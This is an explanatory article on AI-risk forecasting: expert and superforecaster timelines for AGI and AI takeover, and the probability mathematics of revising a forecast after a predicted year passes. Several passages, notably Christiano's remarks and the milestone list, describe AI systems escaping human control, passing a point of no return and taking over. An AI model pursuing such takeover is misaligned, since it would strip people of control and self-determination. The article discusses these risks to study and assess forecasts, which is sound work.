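# How predictions of dangerous AI change when their deadlines pass

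## What is being forecast, and who disagrees

Forecasts of dangerous AI are predictions of when artificial intelligence will become powerful enough to escape human control, and of what would happen then. AI researchers, company heads, economists and professional forecasters all make them. Some expect human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, either of which is usually called "doom" in slang, while others expect neither. People on both sides have named specific years, and they have since revised many of them.

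The forecasts differ widely. On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said a takeover would mean that AI systems pursuing goals controlled Earth as humans do now, and that a US president who wanted to stop them would have no more success than a civilian trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and said that even if they didn't, human self-determination would be over. He found it hard to say exactly what he meant by "high", but he put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin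 flip" if development runs as fast as it can. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, conceded at the same event that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed.

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview published a week later, Christiano gave more exact numbers: roughly a 10% chance of AI takeover within a year, and "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence in the same year if nobody slows down. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Meanwhile, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that beats skilled professionals at nearly all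 mental work, around 2050.

Much of that gap reflects real disagreement, since nobody who expects AGI around 2050 can also think a takeover by 2029 is as likely as not. But Christiano was talking about a catastrophe, while the experts were talking about a capability, and the experts answered in the spring, before the series of results that alarmed him.

### When it comes, and whether it ends badly

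The words "pessimist" and "optimist" conflate when powerful AI will arrive with whether its arrival will end in disaster. Here, a pessimist is someone who thinks disaster is likely, regardless of when they expect powerful AI. An optimist thinks disaster is unlikely, perhaps because they expect powerful AI to take a long time to arrive or to turn out well.

Christiano gives separate figures for superintelligence and takeover. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence assumes no slowdown, while his 10% chance of takeover allows for one, so their ratio, about 30%, isn't his estimate of the chance that superintelligence would end in takeover. With developers going at full speed, he puts the year's takeover risk at "significantly more than" 10%. If a takeover that soon requires superintelligence, he must think superintelligence built next year in a race would end in takeover well over 30% of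 the time.

All four combinations of answers have defenders. Christiano answers "soon" and "bad", as does the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to outdo human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They write that companies are not on track to align such AI, meaning to make it pursue what its builders intend.

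Many of the people building AI expect AGI to arrive soon and turn out well. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman looked forward to superintelligence and a "glorious future". Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, shares this view more hesitantly. In *My AI Opinions* he gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2034, and the story he finds most likely ends well. But he sees a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want humanity gone. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as a dictator with an obedient AI, or a nuclear war on the way. If that 30% is a share of the remaining 80%, the bad outcomes total 44%. Some of them leave humans in charge and so don't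 count as doom in the sense used here, but the total is high enough that "optimist" describes him only loosely.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, expected AGI to arrive late and turn out badly. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, written in 2023, he put his median for AGI at "2075ish" and gave it at most a 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years. He also wrote, "If AGI comes, everyone dies." The science educator Justin Helps gave a similar forecast in *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, where he told Shapira that the chance of doom was 5% by 2040 and 70% by 2100.

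Superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, roughly fit the view that AGI will come late and be good. Those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel give 2047 as their median for AGI, assuming it comes this century, and 69.8% of them expect AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. But 20 years from 2026 is 2046, so the second forecast mostly covers the years before they expect AGI and is weak evidence of what they think AGI would do.

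Some forecasters dislike the second question as posed. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree about dates. Their discussion moves away from "utopia vs. doom" towards economic forces and many separate AI agents.

A year that passes without AGI is evidence about when AGI will arrive, but it is little evidence about how badly its arrival will go. Every prediction of AGI by 2027 could fail, and Benson-Tilsen would still have no reason to feel safer about 2075.

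### From automated coding to catastrophe

"When" also needs an object. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six things a timeline might be counting down to, from an AI with some particular capability to the physical death of every human. A fairly standard chain, with definitions from the people who forecast it, goes like this:

1. **Automated Coder.** An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The definition comes from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.
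2. **Superhuman AI Researcher.** A company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human ones with no AI.
3. **AGI.** For Alexander, AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The AI Futures Project has a stricter milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
4. **Superintelligence.** Alexander's most demanding version could, if it had its own labs and factories, produce a century of technological progress in a year.
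5. **Point of no return.** If an AI wanted to eliminate humanity, humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping it.
6. **Takeover or extinction.** The AI does want something of the kind, and acts.

Alexander gives separate probabilities for how long after AGI later stages will arrive. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields less than four years after AGI. For the gap between AGI and the point of no return, he gives a 25% chance of less than three years, 50% of less than ten and 75% of less than fifty. Adding the ten-year median gap to his 2034 median for AGI puts the point of no return around 2044, though this is rough because medians don't strictly add. Even then, he gives only a 20% chance that the AI wants humanity dead, so his AGI date should not be read as a predicted date for the end of the world.

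Forecasters disagree about whether the links hold. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI was causing most of the current acceleration. Largely because of this, Lifland and colleagues now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the second step. People with long timelines often grant that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that automated research leads quickly to mastery of everything else, since progress elsewhere may have to wait for data that is slow to collect. METR measured AI research at an AI company, so its findings can't settle that question. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have worked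 it out.

Mowshowitz disagrees. He argues that once AI does the research, it builds better AI, which does better research, and that TED-AI follows soon after. But he is less confident about the later steps. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and calls passing the point of no return that year realistic but unlikely.

The vocabulary makes all this worse. Tadepalli treats TED-AI as superintelligence. By Alexander's century-in-a-year standard it might be nowhere near.

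### A timeline is a spread of dates

A forecaster who names one year is compressing something. Properly stated, a timeline gives a probability for every date. Take an invented forecaster at the start of 2027 who holds these beliefs about AGI:

| Period | Chance in each year | Chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 12% | 34% |
| 2030 | 9% | 43% |
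| 2031 | 7% | 50% |
| 2032–2036 | 4% | 70% |
| 2037–2046 | 1.5% | 85% |
| 2047–2076 | 0.5% | 100% |

The forecaster's most likely year for AGI (the mode) is 2028. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives AGI an even chance of having arrived, is the end of 2031. The mean, which weights every year by its probability, is about 2037. The three differ because AGI can't arrive before now but could arrive decades later, so the distribution has a long tail only on the late side. Moving the latest 15% of the probability a century later would raise the mean to about 2052 but leave the mode and median unchanged. A good reason not to quote a mean is that it doesn't exist if the forecaster gives any chance to "never".

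All three numbers describe the same belief, but they would give very different impressions in a headline. This person would truthfully name 2028 as the most likely year while thinking it 78% likely that 2028 will end without AGI. In real forecasts, too, the most likely year can come before the median. The year in *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely year at publication, and their medians were somewhat later. Alexander's most likely story has AGI in 2031, three years before his median, and he gives a 25% chance that it comes after 2045.

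The same confusion occurs in claims that aren't about dates. Christiano told his Toronto audience that for most of them, an AI accident was their most likely cause of death. Wells put "AI will probably kill most of us" under the headline. That doesn't follow from Christiano's claim, because the most likely of many causes of death can still have a probability well below 50%.

The percentages are also less firm than they look. Benson-Tilsen called his own "butt-numbers". In his later dialogue with the researcher Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Demski said that his median estimate for the arrival of superintelligence was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after talking to *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

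### How to mark a forecast

Marking a forecast requires a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute has a careful one for AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists. A panel vote is open to dispute, but it does provide a test. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, picks out a contrasting case. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Benaich marks his own predictions every year, fairly strictly, but without a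 definition it is hard to see how he will mark this one.

Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they put at 70% occur. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because a forecaster who always gives the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated and tell you nothing about any particular case.

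The Brier score rewards both calibration and informativeness. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5 on one leaderboard in October 2025. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, which makes the Brier score what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. For example, someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

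Scoring forecasts reveals little when the event is rare and the forecasts are few. Suppose no takeover happens in the year after Christiano's interview. His 10% forecast would then have a squared error of 0.01, and a sceptic's 1% forecast would have a squared error of 0.0001. The sceptic would score better, but by so little that one year without a takeover is weak evidence of who understood the risk.

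### The optimist's deadline

Optimists also make dated claims, though people seldom ask them about these. A forecaster's "non-doom time" is the period for which they are confident that no AI catastrophe will happen. Anyone who says dangerous AI is decades away has given at least a rough one. Pessimists can have one too. Helps's forecast of a 5% chance of doom by 2040 is equivalent to 95% confidence that the world will reach 2040 without it.

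When the year of a doom date ends without a catastrophe, everyone can see that the forecast was wrong, whereas only a catastrophe can prove a non-doom time wrong outright, and it may leave nobody alive to notice. But a non-doom time usually rests on a claim that AI won't have some capability before a given year, and that claim can be publicly proven wrong. Tadepalli's doubt about superintelligence in 2027 is one such claim, and it can be checked at the end of that year. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had made the largest errors, by expecting too little progress.

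## What a passed deadline should do to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an even chance of arriving within ten years, and five years pass without it. If the forecaster has learned nothing else in that time, the laws of probability require them to move the date by which they give AGI an even chance later, so changing it isn't dishonest.

Each year that passes without AGI should move a forecast's median arrival date later. The forecast starts with half its probability before the median and half after. A year without AGI rules out some of the earlier dates and none of the later ones, so most of the remaining probability lies after the old median, and the new median must be later. This holds for a forecast of any shape, as long as the forecaster gave AGI some chance of arriving in the years that have passed, though the shape determines how far the median moves.

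### Three forecasts after five empty years

The simplest forecast assumes a constant hazard, which is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it hasn't happened yet. A hazard of 6.7% a year puts the median ten years away. Because the hazard doesn't change, the median stays ten years away for as long as the event hasn't happened. But after five years without the event, the chance of it happening by the original median date has dropped from 50% to 29%.

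If the hazard really is constant, this forecaster is right to say every January that AGI is ten years off, even though the repetition looks ridiculous. A constant hazard is a good assumption for many kinds of accident, but a more doubtful one for a technology that people build up to over many years.

A second forecaster is sure that AGI will come within 20 years and thinks every year equally likely, so this median also starts ten years away. After five years without AGI, 15 years remain, and the new median is 7.5 years away. The median date has moved 2.5 years later, but it is closer than it was at the start, and the chance of AGI arriving in the next year has risen from 5% to 6.7%.

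The third forecaster gives even odds to two hypotheses. Both assume a constant hazard for AGI, but the median is three years on the fast hypothesis and 30 years on the slow one. The combined median is about eight years away. Five years then pass without AGI. This had a 31% chance of happening if the fast hypothesis is true and an 89% chance if the slow one is, so the probability of the fast hypothesis falls from 50% to about 26%. The combined median is now about 17 years away, which puts the forecast date more than 14 years later than the original one.

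| | Constant hazard | Equal chances over 20 years | Fast or slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 10 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 8 years ahead |
| Median after five empty years | 10 years ahead | 7.5 years ahead | 17 years ahead |
| Chance of the event by the original median date, after five empty years | 29% | 33% | 17% |
| Chance in the next year, before and after | 6.7%, 6.7% | 5%, 6.7% | 11%, 7% |

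The third case is probably the most like real AI forecasting, since much of the disagreement is about whether current methods lead to AGI at all. It is also the case where an honest revision looks worst. The forecaster's original beliefs required moving the date back by 14 years over a five-year period, even though a change that large looks like the collapse of a whole view.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy extends this reasoning beyond two hypotheses. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method, which treats every year since the Dartmouth Conference of 1956, the usual founding date of the field, as one attempt at AGI with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for events nobody has yet seen, puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(N + 2) after N failures.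 After 65 failures, that is 1 in 67. But the rule gives implausibly high chances early on. It implies that the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year.

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose a starting chance and how firmly to hold it. Someone who starts at 1 in 100 and holds it loosely should drop to 1 in 200 after 100 years without success. Someone who holds it ten times as firmly should drop only to 1 in 110. So two people who start with the same chance can rationally disagree about how much those 100 years should lower it.

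Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, though other settings that seemed plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. Epoch AI counts among the method's weaknesses that it leaves out direct evidence of how close AI is to AGI. The method is useful for showing how much a forecast should change simply because years have passed without AGI, but it is a poor guide for anyone who can also observe what AI systems now do.

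People find this kind of updating hard even when the subject is a lost letter. In an experiment reported in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994), the letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely. The chance that it is in the desk falls to 67% after four empty drawers and 33% after seven, while the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% at the start to 17% and then 33%. None of the 61 students in the first group worked out the desk numbers correctly, and many kept one of the two probabilities fixed. The students had learned in statistics classes that a run of coin tosses doesn't help predict the next toss, and Falk and colleagues suspect that they applied this lesson to the search, where each failure does change the probabilities.

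When some years of a forecast's window pass without AGI, a sceptic can say that AGI has become less likely to arrive within that window, and a pessimist can say that next year is more dangerous than last year was. Both can be right if the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, assuming it hasn't arrived already, is rising.

### Why the date can't move in advance

A forecaster can know that the date will probably slip and still have no reason to move it now. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. In symbols, E[pₜ₊₁ | p₁, …, pₜ] = pₜ, and mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

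*Beliefs Across Time*, by Denain and Steinhardt, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts each week whether it will rain on Friday. If the forecaster says 80% every Monday and 20% every Tuesday, the forecasts can't be calibrated on both days. They can be if the forecaster says 50% every Monday, then moves to 60% on Tuesday in half the weeks and to 40% in the others.

The constant-hazard forecaster passes this test. At the start, there is a 29% chance that the event happens within five years, which would raise the probability that it happens by the original date to 100%. There is a 71% chance that it doesn't, which would lower the probability to 29%. The weighted average is 50%, the same as the original forecast. A drop is much more likely than a rise, but the rise would be much bigger. Lowering the forecast to 29% in advance would ignore the chance that the event happens within those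 five years.

The rule applies to probabilities and averages, but not necessarily to medians. Suppose the event has a constant 7% chance of happening each year. There is then a 93% chance that next year's median date will be one year later than this year's, and a 7% chance that the event will have happened, about nine and a half years before the old median. Averaged over both outcomes, the median moves later by almost four months a year, so a rational forecaster can expect a published median to move later.

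The philosopher Alan Hájek turned this sort of foreseeable change into a puzzle. A cable installer will come some time between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., with every moment equally likely, and before 8 you have to bet on the morning or the afternoon. You know that after 8 there will be some period, however short, when he hasn't come yet. Part of the morning will be gone and none of the afternoon, so you will then think the afternoon more likely. *On the Cable Guy Paradox* (2006) quotes the principle behind the puzzle, "Avoid Certain Frustration": don't choose an option if you are certain that a rational future self will wish you had taken the other. Following it would mean betting on the afternoon, although both bets are equally likely to win.

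Rowbottom and Baumann (2008) argue in *To Thine Own Self Be Untrue* that Hájek kept the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility and gave up the principles about agreeing with one's future self, but did not clearly explain why those principles fail. In *Avoiding certain frustration, reflection, and the cable guy paradox*, Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff (2008) also conclude that the frustration principle is false.

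The certainty in the puzzle depends on watching the clock continuously. Pruss (2023), in *Predictability of future credence changes*, proves that someone who updates a finite number of times can never be sure that a probability will go up. Suppose you check the door once a minute. If the installer hasn't come after one minute, the probability that he will come in the afternoon rises to 240/479, or 50.1%. But there was a 1 in 480 chance that he would come in that minute, which would have reduced the probability to zero, and the weighted average of the two outcomes is exactly 50%. AI forecasters also update a finite number of times, revising their numbers every few months at most, so they can be very confident that their dates will slip, but never certain.

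### Does a sane forecast wander at random?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and probably the best-known pessimist about AI, has made a stronger demand. In spring 2022, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public questions, twice moved sharply earlier for a weak form of AGI. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) recounts that Yudkowsky complained of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He said that someone who had jumped ahead years before could then follow "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect".

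*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* quotes a similar question from Scott Alexander's blog. He was puzzled by a wartime forecast that fell almost every day. If a share price did that, traders would bet on further falls and their bets would stop the slide, so he wondered why no forecaster had done the same.

Gregory Lewis, a writer on forecasting, answered both of them. He pointed out that a forecast has to match the average of its possible future values, but those values need not be spread evenly on either side. When they are skewed, most updates will go one way, and rarer, larger ones will go the other. Questions that ask whether something will happen by a certain date very often have this skew, because each day without the event leaves less time for it to happen. Forecasters are therefore right to lower their probability slightly each week as time passes.

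The same thing happens without an approaching deadline. Lewis's example was the 2022 French presidential election, with Emmanuel Macron a 60% favourite in January. If Macron is more likely than not to win, the next piece of news is also more likely than not to favour him. A forecaster might go up to 63% on good news and down to 54% on bad. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average is still 60%, but the forecast will most likely climb over the following months. The symmetrical wandering that Yudkowsky described occurs mostly in special cases, such as when a forecast stands at 50%.

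Lewis persuaded Alexander, who linked to the argument in *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022), described it as being about "something I got wrong", and judged that Metaculus was probably not slow to update.

Lewis seems clearly right about the mathematics, and Yudkowsky had correctly written in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that the expected value of a belief after seeing the evidence must equal its value before. But a weaker version of the complaint still holds. Forecasters who are slow to take in news also produce long one-way drifts, presumably more often than good forecasters do. A drift is therefore some evidence of slowness, though how much depends on what the news was.

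Commenters on Jotto999's essay disagreed on that point. The second jump in the Metaculus forecast followed Gato, a single AI system that could play games and handle language. Daniel Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky had a point, because Gato combined already published components and forecasters should have moved earlier. David Johnston, who had a forecast on the question, replied that the doubt had been whether anyone would bother to put those abilities into one system. After Gato, Johnston moved from 2034 to 2026. Johnston was responding to real news, even if someone better informed would have needed less evidence.

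The direction was also less predictable than it looked that spring. Another commenter, "artifex", noted that the median forecast on Metaculus's question about general AI was 2036 in July 2022, 2043 in September, and later 2038.

Being ahead of a crowd that later moves your way is also weak evidence of skill. Lewis imagined ten questions on which a perfectly calibrated crowd says 90% and one bold forecaster says 99%. On nine of them the event happens, the crowd moves up towards the bold forecaster, and the bold forecaster appears to have seen it first. But the bold forecaster gets a worse Brier score, 0.098 against the crowd's 0.090 (lower is better), because the larger penalty for the one miss outweighs the small gains on the other nine.

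### Worry that should come early

Some foreseeable changes of mind reveal a mistake. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, noticed in 2023 that people became more afraid of AI each time a better model came out. This made sense if the model surprised them, but anyone who had expected it should already have been that afraid.

Carlsmith's illustration uses GPT-6, then a distant prospect. Suppose you are 80% confident that it will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your probability today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. You can consistently be 80% confident that this number will rise, because the likely rise of 8 points is balanced by the less likely fall of 32. Someone with the same 80% confidence who says 10% today, but would say 50% if the model turned out to be scary smart, isn't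 consistent, because an 80% chance of ending up at 50% requires at least 40% now.

The martingale rule also means that a probability can have at most a 1 in *x* chance of later becoming *x* times as high. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 1% must therefore be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%.

Carlsmith applied this to his own earlier forecast. In 2021 he put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these implied that, once such AI existed, he would be about 92% sure that things would be fine. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that, so the 5% had been too low.

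Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely can still rationally become more worried. Carlsmith borrowed an example from Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts. You are drifting down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign a mile downstream. You will probably see no sign, and your chance of death will then rise to 10%. Similarly, an optimist who thinks AGI is likely, and disaster unlikely once it comes, should expect to become a little more worried as AGI approaches. But if your estimate jumped from 8% to 50% just because the sign didn't appear, that would mean the first number was wrong.

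This applies to optimists who say they will start worrying when AI can do some particular thing. If they also think AI will probably do it within three years, they should already have more than half of that worry. But Carlsmith added that people who discover an old number was too low should raise it at once, rather than keep the new one low to look consistent.

### How much an empty year counts against a forecaster

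A forecaster who said an event would probably happen in a given year should still lose some credibility if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability a rival gave to it. The new odds favoring the first forecaster over the rival are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a pessimist gives a catastrophe a 10% chance in the coming year and a sceptic gives it 1%. The pessimist therefore gives a quiet year a 90% chance and the sceptic gives it 99%, a ratio of 0.91. If the year passes quietly, someone who trusted them equally should favour the sceptic by only 52% to 48%. If the forecasts were 50% and 5%, the ratio would be 0.53, and a quiet year would nearly halve the odds on the pessimist.

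| Chance given by the pessimist | Chance given by the sceptic | Ratio after an empty year | Trust in the pessimist, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.91 | 48% |
| 27% | 3% | 0.75 | 43% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.53 | 34% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% |

If the catastrophe did happen, the ratio in the first three rows would be about 10 in the pessimist's favour. A pessimist who gave it a low probability loses only a little credibility after a year without it, but would gain a great deal if it happened.

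*Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything is 2028, though he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. If 2028 ended without it, the odds on his forecast relative to that of a sceptic who had said 3% would fall by about a quarter. Ord expects the public to judge the forecast more harshly, because most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

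Small losses add up. Ten years without the predicted event multiply the odds of a 10% yearly chance, relative to a 1% yearly chance, by 0.39. The online edition of Falk and colleagues reprints a longer example by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who imagined a coin tossed once a year since 1956 to decide whether AI arrives. If the coin had a 10% chance each year, 56 years without AI would have a probability of 0.3%. With a 1% chance, the probability would be 57%. The ratio of about 200 to 1 counts against anyone who had claimed 10% a year throughout, but not against someone who thought the chance negligible until 2020 and high afterwards.

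Failed forecasts should be counted separately only if they were made independently. If ten people took the year 2027 from the same scenario and the year passes without the predicted event, that is closer to one failed forecast than to ten.

### When later dates are suspicious

Several postponements in a row prove little about a forecaster. At the outset, the constant-hazard forecaster had a 71% chance of going five years without AGI, and so of publishing five later dates. A better test is how the date responds to other news, because the absence of AGI is only part of what a forecaster learns in a year.

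Suppose the forecaster who gives equal odds to the fast and slow hypotheses expects a year of striking progress with 60% probability if the fast one is true and 20% if the slow one is. If the first year brings striking progress but no AGI, the probability of the fast hypothesis rises from 50% to 71%, and the median date for AGI moves about two years earlier. If the year brings neither striking progress nor AGI, the probability of the fast hypothesis falls to 29%, and the median date moves about nine years later.

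It would be suspicious if a forecaster's date kept moving later despite evidence of fast progress. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky retells what Friedrich Spee, a confessor to accused witches, saw at their trials. A woman was judged guilty if she fled, and also if she stayed, because the devil was said to have detained her. A forecaster reasons in the same way if they move the date later after a quiet year and again after a year of breakthroughs expected under the fast hypothesis. The test applies equally to people who put dangerous AI decades away. If a capability they expected in 2045 appears in 2026, their date has to move earlier. The size of the shift depends on how much they had expected the lack of that capability to hold up the remaining progress.

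## Telling a moved goalpost from an honest revision

A forecaster whose date has slipped from 2027 to 2031 may have done nothing wrong, since an empty year moves an honest median later by arithmetic alone. Or the forecaster may be moving the goalposts, which means changing the event, the deadline or the stated confidence after the fact so that a failed forecast no longer looks like one. The new date is the same either way, so you have to find out why it changed. The usual reasons are these:

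| Why the date changed | Legitimate? | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Time passed without the event | Yes | The earlier probability for each year, from which anyone can work out the new median |
| Evidence arrived | Yes | A dated note of what the forecaster expected to see, next to what happened |
| The forecaster corrected an error in the model | Yes | The old model, rerun with only the error fixed |
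| The forecaster redefined the event | Only if done openly, with the old event still marked | Both definitions, with a date for each |
| The forecaster restated the original confidence | No | The original wording |

Error correction is the trickiest legitimate reason for revising a forecast, because people look for errors when they dislike a result. Joe Carlsmith found that his 5% chance of doom was too low by comparing it with another of his own numbers, and no missed deadline had prompted the check. A forecaster who finds a mistake a month after a missed date may well have found a real one, but forecasts that come true also contain mistakes, and hardly anyone rechecks those.

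Restated confidence is easy to confuse with a fair complaint about being misread. Suppose 2028 passes without the predicted event, and a forecaster who had named that year says, "I only ever gave it one chance in four." If the forecaster gave that number with the original prediction, the complaint is fair. If the number first appears in 2029, it is very weak evidence of what the forecaster believed earlier, even if the forecaster is honest.

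### How experts explain their misses

Even honest people can misreport what they predicted. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins's summary of the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, each expert spread ten points over three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or growing stronger. Their forecasts were barely more accurate than giving each outcome a probability of one third. Many experts also claimed afterwards to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had.

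Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds. Before the outcome was known, he asked them how sure they were of their own theory, and how likely each outcome was if that theory was right and if a rival theory was right. Those answers determine how far an expert's confidence should move afterwards. For example, if an expert is 70% sure of a theory that gives the actual outcome a 20% chance, and the rival theory gives it a 70% chance, the expert's confidence should fall to 40%.

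The experts moved less than that. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, and "foxes", who combine many small ones. Collins reports that when a result surprised them, foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%. In the example, a fox would end up at about 52% and a hedgehog at about 64%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction.

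Tetlock found that experts defended their failed forecasts in several recurring ways. Some said that only their timing was wrong and the event was still coming. Others said that the outcome they predicted had almost happened. For example, experts who in 1988 had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power argued that the coup of August 1991 would have succeeded if the plotters had been more resolute and less drunk. Others blamed an outside shock, said that the conditions attached to their forecast had never been met, or argued that politics is too unpredictable for anyone to be judged on forecasting it. Experts whose forecasts had failed agreed with such defences more than those whose forecasts had come true, and hedgehogs relied on them more than foxes did.

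The defences can be right. Tetlock tried giving forecasters partial credit for near misses and for predictions that came true late, which narrowed the gap in accuracy between hedgehogs and foxes but usually didn't close it.

"Off on timing" is a natural defence for an AI forecaster, but it is hard to judge because it is sometimes true. Someone with a broad spread of dates may have thought all along that AGI would more likely come after the year that has just ended. That forecaster should still lose some credibility for the years that passed without AGI, and Tetlock's experts used the defence to avoid losing any. When a forecaster says that something "almost happened", it helps to ask whether they would also admit that a correct forecast was almost wrong. If a sceptic predicts "no AGI before 2030" and AGI arrives three months into 2030, the sceptic was almost wrong, but I wouldn't expect many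 sceptics to volunteer that.

### Four tests

Since a forecaster's own account is unreliable, it is better to judge a revision from what the forecaster wrote down beforehand.

One test is whether the forecaster stated a probability at the time. If someone wrote only that AGI "could" come in 2027, its failure to arrive that year doesn't count against the claim. Others can work out how much credibility a forecaster should lose when the forecast included a number.

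One test is whether the forecaster specified the event being predicted. Critics, like forecasters, can change that event afterward. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links archived news reports to a numbered list of AI forecasts. In October 2026 it linked a study of coding agents to a forecast that AI would write 90% of code. The study found that the agents produced more code but no more finished software. The forecast was about code, so anyone who marked it wrong because of the missing software would be moving the goalposts.

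A revised prediction is more credible if the forecaster gave the reason for the change before the miss. For example, slower growth in chip supply is a good reason for delay if the forecaster said in 2025 that their date depended on supply growing at the current rate. If they first mention this in 2028, after the miss, it may still be true, but almost any miss has some explanation of that kind.

One test of an honest revision is whether the forecaster also moves the date earlier when the evidence points that way. Passing this test shows only that the forecaster responds to evidence, not that the dates are accurate. A forecaster who has only moved dates later may have been responding to several years of slow progress, so it is also necessary to check what the evidence was at the time.

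### When the bar for intelligence rises

Optimists are open to the same suspicion. A sceptic can say that no machine is really intelligent until it can do some task, then name a harder task once a machine does it. In November 2025, Béchard complained in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* that people "constantly move the targets for AGI". The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, was a famous standard for decades. GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025, and Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) repeated Béchard's remark that "the achievement barely made the news".

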